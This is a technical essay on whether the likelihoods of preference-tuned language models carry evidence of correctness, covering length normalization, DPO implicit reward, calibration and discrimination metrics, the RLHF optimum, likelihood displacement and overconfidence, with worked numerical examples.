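# Whether a preference-tuned language model's own likelihoods are evidence of correctness

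## Likelihood, implicit reward and what counts as evidence of correctness

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", it assigns some probability to every answer it could produce, including "You may develop arthritis" and "You will not develop arthritis from it". The first answer is a popular myth, and OpenAI's GPT-3 gave almost exactly that answer when Lin, Hilton and Evans asked it the question for *TruthfulQA* (2021), their collection of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

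People who build on language models use a model's probabilities to flag likely errors and to choose among several attempts at the same problem. Both uses depend on the probabilities carrying information about which answer is right. But developers have further trained the models most people use towards responses that human or AI raters prefer, and this preference tuning changes the probabilities. After tuning, a high probability might mean that an answer is true, that raters like answers of that kind, or only that the wording is common.

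Developers publish little evidence on whether a model's likelihoods indicate correctness. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did.

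### The probability of an answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

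This is the answer's likelihood. A researcher can measure it by feeding the question and the answer into the model together and reading off the probability of each token, without having the model write the answer itself.

In an invented example, the four words of the myth "You may develop arthritis" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.08. The seven words of the correct answer, "You will not develop arthritis from it", have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.013. In practice, people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −2.53 for the myth and −4.35 for the correct answer.

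So the myth is six times as likely, but part of that gap is just length. No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. The usual remedy is length normalization, which replaces the product by the geometric mean of the token probabilities (with $y_{<t}$ short for all the tokens before the $t$-th):

$$p(y \mid x)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

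Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is one divided by the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities. The myth now has a geometric mean of 0.532, slightly below the correct answer's 0.537. But the correct answer's average is raised by the words "from it", which are easy to predict. Removing them barely changes the claim, yet it lowers the correct answer's geometric mean to 0.504, below the myth's again.

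Something similar happens in real models. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular and plural forms of the same verb. After the early stages of training, a singular form that took two tokens always had a higher average log-probability than a plural form that took one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that would explain this. In all five models studied, certainty was higher on the later pieces of a word than on its first piece, because the first piece largely determines the rest.

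Neither score is the right one in general. Normalization removes only some of the length bias (*UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, 2025), and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) kept the plain sum as a second baseline in its multiple-choice experiments because it performed so well. A finding that "the model's probability" tracks truth may therefore hold for only one of the two scores.

### From base model to released model

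Preference tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its likelihoods therefore reflect what people write, including myths. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but do not want it to assert that misconception in half of its replies on the subject.

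Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the same next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with good responses, so the model learns to answer in the desired format and style.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the fine-tuned model on human preferences. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra output that gives each response a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model.

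Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with larger steps on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. A model tuned this way also supplies a score of its own, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

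Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the tuned model's likelihood for the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training keeps the tuned model close to the reference model. The training objective justifies calling this ratio a reward.

Likelihood and implicit reward can rank the same pair of answers differently. Suppose tuning halves the probability of the arthritis myth, from 0.08 to 0.04, and triples that of the correct answer, from 0.013 to 0.039. The myth is still slightly more likely, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, its implicit reward is −0.07 and the correct answer's is +0.11. Implicit reward depends on how much tuning changed each answer's probability, so it can be higher for an answer that is still less likely. Length also matters, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues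 (2024) show in *From r to Q*.

Most released "instruct" models have been through several of these procedures. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented example from the Allen Institute for AI, which used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. Mistral trained the instruct versions of *Ministral 3* (2026) with supervised fine-tuning and then a form of DPO in which a reward model ranks fresh samples during training.

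The word "preference" can mislead, because some preference pairs are labeled without anyone comparing the two responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, the "preferred" response was whatever a 32-billion-parameter model wrote, and the "rejected" one was whatever a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote.

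This limits what a comparison between a base model and its instruct version can show. For example, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured worse calibration in the instruct versions of six open-weight models, but preference tuning is only one part of the post-training that produced that loss. To attribute a change to one stage, researchers need the checkpoints between stages. Olmo 3 provides them, and the work on sycophantic agreement used them to show that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of such agreement (roughly, its readiness to side with the user) more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up afterwards.

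### What makes a score evidence

A score is evidence of correctness if it is more probable given a right answer than given a wrong one. In the standard Bayesian account, which Yudkowsky and So8res give in *Strength of Bayesian evidence*, the ratio of those two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, but "evidence ratio" is safer here because "likelihood ratio" could be confused with the unrelated likelihood a language model assigns to a text.

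Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 600 right, so the prior odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 2. Call a likelihood "high" if it is above some cutoff, and suppose that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have high likelihoods. The evidence ratio is then 2, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives posterior odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of being right. Counting gives the same result, since 480 right answers and 160 wrong ones have high likelihoods. Low likelihoods occur for 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so the evidence ratio is one third and a low likelihood reduces the chance of being right to 33%.

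A ratio barely above 1 is still evidence, but weak evidence. With a ratio of 1.1, a high score would raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 62%.

The ratio, and therefore whether likelihood is evidence of correctness, also depends on the set of questions. In a set of 1,000 questions like the one about knuckles, where the familiar answer is a myth, high scores might go to 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The ratio would then be one half. With the same model, cutoff and prior odds as before, a high score would lower the chance that an answer is right to 43%.

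### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test confidence scores for calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Scores discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scale.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

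$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

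Ten answers, six right and four wrong, are enough to show how these measures differ. A "sharp" score gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.89. A "flat" score gives all ten 0.60.

| | Sharp score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0.36 | 0 |
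| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The sharp score ranks answers perfectly but is badly overconfident, while the flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between answers. The flat score does better here on the Brier score, which depends on both ranking and calibration. Yet the sharp score is far more useful to anyone who has a few answers with known outcomes, because they can learn that 0.89 means "wrong" and relabel it. Relabelling can't improve the flat score, because its evidence ratio, as defined in the previous section, is exactly 1.

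A finding that preference tuning damages calibration does not by itself show that the likelihoods have lost information about correctness, because they may only need recalibrating. Good calibration is also weak evidence that a confidence signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three kinds of confidence signal had nearly identical expected calibration errors (ECEs), between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet one of them, based on the model's behaviour, had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence. (Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how far accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers.) The ECEs came from somewhat different questions for each signal, so they are only roughly comparable.

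### Truth, approval and familiarity

Even a likelihood that separates right answers from wrong ones may do so indirectly. It could track truth, but it could also track approval (how strongly the raters behind the preference data favour a response, whether or not it is true) or familiarity (how typical the wording is of text the model has trained on or writes itself).

Truth and familiarity usually go together. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) describe the natural expectation that correct continuations are more likely because most training text is correct, but they call this intuition too simple.

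It is too simple partly because some errors are consistent and others are scattered. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments with very small models trained on equal parts correct and incorrect answers. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47% of pairs, no better than chance. When the errors were spread over ten rules, the figure was 90%. The total probability on false answers did not fall, but it was divided among more of them, so each was less likely to outrank the correct answer. By that logic, models favor the truth over scattered mistakes but not over a mistake that everyone makes in the same way, such as the knuckle myth.

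Models also seem to fall back on familiar answers. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged or compressed eight models and asked them for capital cities. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, the wrong name was more frequent than the correct one in 62–100% of cases. Intact models may make different errors.

Raters' approval overlaps with truth because raters often notice mistakes and mark them down. It also overlaps with familiarity because, as psychologists have long found, people judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and modelled helpfulness as true usefulness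 plus a weight times the response's log-likelihood under a base model. A weight of zero would mean that typical wording did not raise the helpfulness rating. The estimated weight was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, which may correlate with typical wording, so some of that weight probably reflects real differences in quality.

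AI raters show a similar pattern. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), models acting as judges favoured responses from their own model family. They also assigned those responses an average log-probability that was 0.69 higher, or about a factor of two in probability per token. Accounting for likelihood reduced the family preference by 61%, but it is still unclear whether likelihood causes the preference.

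The knuckle myth is familiar, and a rater who believes it will approve of it, so a model that follows both familiarity and approval could rank the wrong answer first. *TruthfulQA* consists of questions like this. In 2021, Lin and colleagues used models' likelihoods to rank its reference answers, and no model did significantly better than guessing. They had built the set to be hard for GPT-3 by discarding questions it consistently got right, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions. In 2026, Zenn and Geiping found that on more ordinary benchmarks, likelier answers from post-trained models were mostly more accurate. Their finding doesn't establish the cause, because on ordinary questions the correct answers are also the familiar ones and the ones raters approve of.

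### Different questions and the same question

A good result can also mislead because people can use a score for two kinds of comparison. They can compare answers to different questions, for example to decide whether to trust the model more about knuckles or about the capital of France. They can also compare answers to the same question, for example to choose between the myth and the correct answer when the model has produced both.

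Zhou and colleagues give a worked example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the easy question right nine times, and all ten answers receive a score of 1. It gets the hard question right once, and all ten answers receive a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because the score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

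A confidence score can also be well calibrated yet barely distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence scores on 30 responses per question from nine instruction-tuned models. The best calibrated score, a yes-or-no statement by the model about its own answer, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005 after rescaling. Given a right and a wrong response to the same question, this score was higher for the right one only 52% of the time. Length-normalized likelihood had by far the worst ECE, 0.090, but was higher for the right response 59% of the time.

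A system that decides when to abstain or call in a person needs a score that works across questions, while one that picks the best of several attempts needs a score that works within a question. The second task seems harder. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty was weaker at it in all five of their models, with every measure they tried.

The implicit reward is suited by construction to comparing answers to the same prompt. Preference pairs always consist of two such answers, and the reward formula omits a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for any two answers to the knuckle question, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. It does not cancel between an answer to the knuckle question and an answer to a question about France, so the one with the higher implicit reward need not be the better answer.

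## What the training objectives imply for likelihoods

Base models and preference-tuned models are trained to minimize different losses, so their likelihoods should mean different things. We can derive from each loss what the likelihoods would mean if training worked perfectly.

### Why next-token training rewards honest probabilities

Base models learn by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70% of the texts that open in a certain way continue with word A and 30% continue with word B. A model that gives A the probability $p$ has an average loss of

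$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The expected loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.76 at $p = 0.9$, and lowest, at 0.61, when $p$ is the true frequency of 0.7. The minimum falls at the true frequency whatever that frequency is. Neither exaggerating nor hedging can improve the expected score, so statisticians call this loss a proper scoring rule.

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in text. If 70% of the texts that discuss whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis contain the myth that it does, log loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.7.

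Log loss also applies to tokens, while users care about meanings. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked when a model's probabilities should be calibrated over meanings. They group a model's possible answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group, estimating these totals by sampling 50 answers and counting how many fall in each group. The model's confidence is the total for the largest group. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the largest group is the right answer 70% of the time.

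Their central theorem ties this kind of calibration to log loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions where it is right only 60% of the time. The adjustment scales down the probability of every answer in the largest group until the group totals 60%, and scales up all the others to fill the remaining 40%. On the 60% of questions where the largest group was right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average loss therefore drops by about 0.023. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

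Whether real base models meet that condition is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide among meanings. The prediction has to come this early because a model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall it must start by changing the probabilities of the first token. They rely on a weaker result from an earlier paper for the first claim and prove a weaker version of the second. Testing whether a model can predict how its answers will divide doesn't require knowing the right answers. Researchers can train a small add-on to the model and see whether it predicts the model's spread of answers from the question alone.

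The theory says where to expect failures, and their own measurements mostly agree with it:

- Preference tuning and reinforcement learning don't minimize log loss, so the guarantee lapses, although a tuned model could still happen to be calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning does minimize log loss and keeps the guarantee.
- A model that reasons step by step often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem.
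- Questions whose correct answers differ systematically from the training text fall outside the theory. *TruthfulQA* is the example they give.

Even where the theory holds, it implies little about the likelihood of any one wording. If a model's 70% confidence in an answer is split equally among seven phrasings, each phrasing has a likelihood of 10%.

A base model's calibrated next-token probabilities are a better guide for a one-line answer than for a page of explanation. The model is trained on human text, but when it writes, it reads its own output, and small errors build up. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it writes itself. The two should match. In base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, entropy per token rose above log loss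 as the text got longer. Larger models did only slightly better on prose. If the error shrinks as slowly as some of the paper's estimates suggest, reducing it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

### The optimum of preference tuning

RLHF has a different objective. For a prompt $x$, it looks for the distribution over answers $\pi$ that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

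$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

The best $\pi$ has an exact formula, which takes three steps to find. First, since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

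$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. The second step is to divide it by its own total:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

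Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The last step is to take logarithms:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) give the same closed form in *Explicit Preference Optimization* and point out that it holds for any reward function. Rearranging this closed form gives the DPO loss.

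The first term on the right reflects the answer's familiarity and whatever truth the reference model had learned. The second is approval as measured by the reward model. The third depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared.

For two such answers, the formula implies that tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. This has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the raters' approval as the evidence. The update moves the model towards the truth if and only if the raters favour true answers.

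Suppose a question has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the right one a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the right answer has the higher reward, its odds go from 1.5 to 11.1 and its probability rises to 0.92. If the wrong answer does, the right one's odds drop to 0.2 and its probability to 0.17.

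| | Reference model | Raters favour the right answer | Raters favour the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Implicit reward of the right answer | 0 | +0.042 | −0.127 |
| Implicit reward of the wrong answer | 0 | −0.158 | +0.073 |
| Implicit reward gap, right minus wrong | 0 | +0.200 | −0.200 |

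In both cases the implicit reward recovers the gap of 0.2 exactly, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability and leaves only the approval term and a constant. The implicit reward therefore doesn't reflect that the reference model favoured the right answer in the last column. The tuned likelihood does reflect this, since the right answer would have ended up at 0.12 rather than 0.17 if the reference model had started at even odds.

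A gap of 0.2 is also small. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. A gap of 0.2 means that 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% the other. That is enough to move the probability of the right answer to 0.92 or 0.17, depending on which answer most raters prefer. If 51% preferred the wrong answer, a gap of 0.04, the two answers would be equally likely.

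This happens because $\beta$ is small, and dividing the reward by it makes the reward ten times larger. If $\beta$ were 1, the same split among raters would leave the right answer at 0.65 or 0.55, still ahead in both cases.

The tuned probability of 0.92 is not an estimate of any frequency. The reference model gave the answer a probability of 0.60, and 55% of raters preferred it. The objective does not push the tuned probability towards the share of texts that contain the answer or the share of questions on which the model is right. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models concentrated their probability on fewer continuations than their base versions did (lower entropy) and predicted human text less accurately (higher log loss).

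### What the DPO loss leaves open

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The loss depends only on the margin $u$, the difference between the two implicit rewards, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. Suppose tuning cuts the preferred answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.15 and the rejected answer's from 0.20 to 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin grows from 0 to 0.23 and the loss falls, although both answers are now less likely. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.50 to 0.84, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on their content.

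Increasing the margin also lowers the loss at every finite margin, because the slope of the loss, $-\sigma(-u)$, is always negative. The slope shrinks from −0.5 at a margin of 0 to −0.12 at 2 and −0.007 at 5.

This happens because each pair usually has a single label. If many raters judged the same pair and 55% chose $y_w$, their conflicting labels would balance at a reward gap of about 0.2. A single label is equivalent to unanimous agreement, which the Bradley–Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap.

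Hu and colleagues point out that when every prompt has one pair of answers and one label, the solutions that minimize the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A tuned model that reached such a solution would lose the familiarity term and the knowledge that came with it. Trained models do still resemble their reference models, though the loss doesn't cause this. Hu and colleagues attribute the resemblance to implicit constraints on training.

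### Preferred answers can lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred responses become less likely even as the DPO loss goes down. They showed it in a very simple setting where each prompt gave a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this for ten prompts.

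"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The paper calls the second change benign because the meaning is the same. It would still badly mislead anyone who took the likelihood of the exact string "Yes" as the model's confidence.

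Their explanation is geometric. A model scores each candidate token by how well the token's vector matches a vector that summarizes the context. A DPO step moves the context vector towards "No" and away from "Never". What the two words share, presumably their negative meaning, largely cancels, and the remaining direction can match "Yes" better than "No". The effect is stronger when the model's internal representations of the two responses are more similar.

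It also occurs with full-length responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented the drop. A right and a wrong answer that differ only in a name or a date are also similar, so the same thing could plausibly happen with pairs of factual answers.

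*From r to Q* gives another reason for displacement. The average of the implicit reward over the reference model's own responses equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the table above, for example, the implicit rewards, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, average −0.038 when the raters favour the right answer and −0.047 when they favour the wrong one.

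Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes those responses typical of the reference model, so their average implicit reward has to fall during DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning in an experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. But Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in base models without the initial fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

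A negative implicit reward is therefore not evidence that an answer is bad. A drop in an answer's likelihood after DPO is not evidence of this either, since DPO can lower the likelihood even of answers that raters preferred.

### Do growing margins make a model overconfident?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that DPO makes a model overconfident about facts it doesn't know. They consider a preference pair about such a fact, where both answers start out about equally unlikely under the reference model. The DPO loss keeps pushing up the margin between the two answers. They argue that the model can only widen this margin by inflating its final scores for tokens, until the leading token is far ahead of the runner-up and its probability approaches 1. If the model knows no more than before, its expected calibration error (ECE) increases.

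DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, however large the gap already is. Log loss on a single observed token also keeps falling until the token's probability reaches 1. This doesn't make base models overconfident, because similar contexts continue in different ways and developers stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that image classifiers are often overconfident because their developers do train past that point. If so, the risk of overconfidence in DPO would come mainly from making many passes over pairs with one label each.

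The argument also relies on two different margins. The DPO loss widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, while overconfidence depends on the margin between the model's top answer and all the others. In likelihood displacement, the first margin grows even though the preferred answer becomes less likely.

The conclusion also holds only if tuning leaves the model's factual knowledge unchanged. If a model has 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If tuning raises its confidence to 92% and it still gets 60 right, its ECE rises to 0.32. If tuning also helped it get 92 right, its ECE would still be 0. Huang and colleagues state this condition, but they don't prove the conclusion they draw from it. According to their appendix, the corollary they cite concerns a decoding method.

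In their main stress test, the model's knowledge did not stay fixed. They ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same data and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. Between the first pass and the tenth, the leading token's advantage over the runner-up grew from 3.61 to 4.51 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410, but accuracy also fell, from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so lost accuracy accounts for over a third of the rise in ECE and higher confidence for the rest.

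The number of wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth. It then fell to 2,137 after the tenth, although the margin was still growing.

Qwen3-8B is harder for the theory to explain. Its margin stayed near 2.20 under DPO, with no runaway growth. Huang and colleagues note that the model started with high entropy, meaning its probability was spread across many answers, and treat it as a negative control. But their theorem assumes a reference model with high entropy.

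Growing margins probably contribute to overconfidence when DPO training is long, but the loss alone doesn't imply that they do. Huang and colleagues then cap the margin, which tests the link more directly.

### The trade-off between prior probability and reward

The formula for the optimum also says something about the text a tuned model writes. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. Suppose the model writes a very large number of responses. The average of their log-probabilities under the tuned model settles close to a fixed value, the negative of the model's entropy. If $\log Z$ is constant too, the formula leaves

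$$\text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{ref}} \;+\; \frac{\text{average reward}}{\beta} \;\approx\; \text{constant}$$

The average reward can therefore rise only if the average log-probability under the reference model falls. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a set of responses whose average reward is 0.2 higher should have an average reference log-probability that is 2 lower.

This holds for large sets of responses, but individual responses can follow the opposite pattern. Clear, helpful text is often both more probable under the reference model and more popular with raters. Tan and colleagues predicted that Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two quantities reverses when the data are grouped, would appear here.

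They tested the prediction on a version of Llama 2 7B tuned with RLHF to be helpful, using its own reference and reward models. They sampled 2,000 responses at each of 25 settings, which differed in temperature (how random the sampling is) and in how they cut off improbable tokens. Across individual responses, probability under the reference model and reward had a positive rank correlation of 0.38. When they resampled these responses into large sets, the correlation between the sets' average probability and average reward was −0.93. Sets from the same setting have nearly the same averages, so the −0.93 mostly reflects differences between the 25 settings. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with a higher average reward.

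In this experiment, comparing single responses suggests that raters approve of familiar text, while comparing sampling settings suggests the reverse. Both conclusions are right for their own comparison, but they show nothing about truth, because the experiment measures "quality" as the score from a reward model for helpfulness.

### If training stops short of the optimum

These results about preference tuning, except those on the DPO loss itself, assume that training reaches its optimum. The derivation lets the model assign any probability to any answer, separately for each prompt, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change made for one question affects others. The network also learns from a small sample of the possible answers, and developers stop training early. Hu and colleagues note that common measures such as early stopping and weight decay, which keeps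 the parameters small, can obscure the connection between DPO and RLHF.

Stopping training early can make likelihoods better evidence in one way and worse in another. It preserves more of the reference model's knowledge, which matters most for DPO on pairs that were each labeled only once, because fully minimizing the loss would erase that knowledge. But it also means that the implicit reward may not equal the raters' approval. The reward then reflects how much training changed each answer's likelihood, including through side effects such as displacement. Tuned models rank many preference pairs in the wrong order.

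Tan and colleagues, following the original work on DPO, explain that any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward function, namely its own implicit reward. We can therefore always split a tuned likelihood into familiarity and implicit reward, even if training fell far short of the optimum for the raters' actual preferences. But we can read the implicit reward as what raters approve of only if training came close to that optimum.

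## The same models measured before and after tuning

In theory, a base model's probabilities should roughly match how often it is right, while a preference-tuned model's need not. Since 2022, researchers have tested this directly by giving both versions of a model the same questions. They have mostly found that the tuned version is less well calibrated, usually because it is overconfident. Fewer have measured whether its likelihoods still rank right answers above wrong ones.

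### The early reports

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models on multiple-choice questions. They listed the options by letter and measured the probability of each letter, so the wording of an answer couldn't affect its score. Their largest base model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated in this format, even on *TruthfulQA*, but calibration became much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above".

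They also ran what they call a quick experiment on models tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. This means dividing every log-probability by 2.5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one letter has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, this lowers the 0.97 to 0.68 without changing how the letters rank.

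The formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests when such a simple fix can work. Suppose the reward is higher for answers that the reference model already found likely, so that $r/\beta$ equals $1.5 \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

$$\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + 1.5 \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log Z = 2.5 \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log Z$$

and a temperature of 2.5 gives back the reference model's probabilities exactly. In this case tuning has exaggerated what the model already believed, and no information is lost. A change of temperature can't undo tuning that moves probability to an answer the reference model thought unlikely. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning, that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

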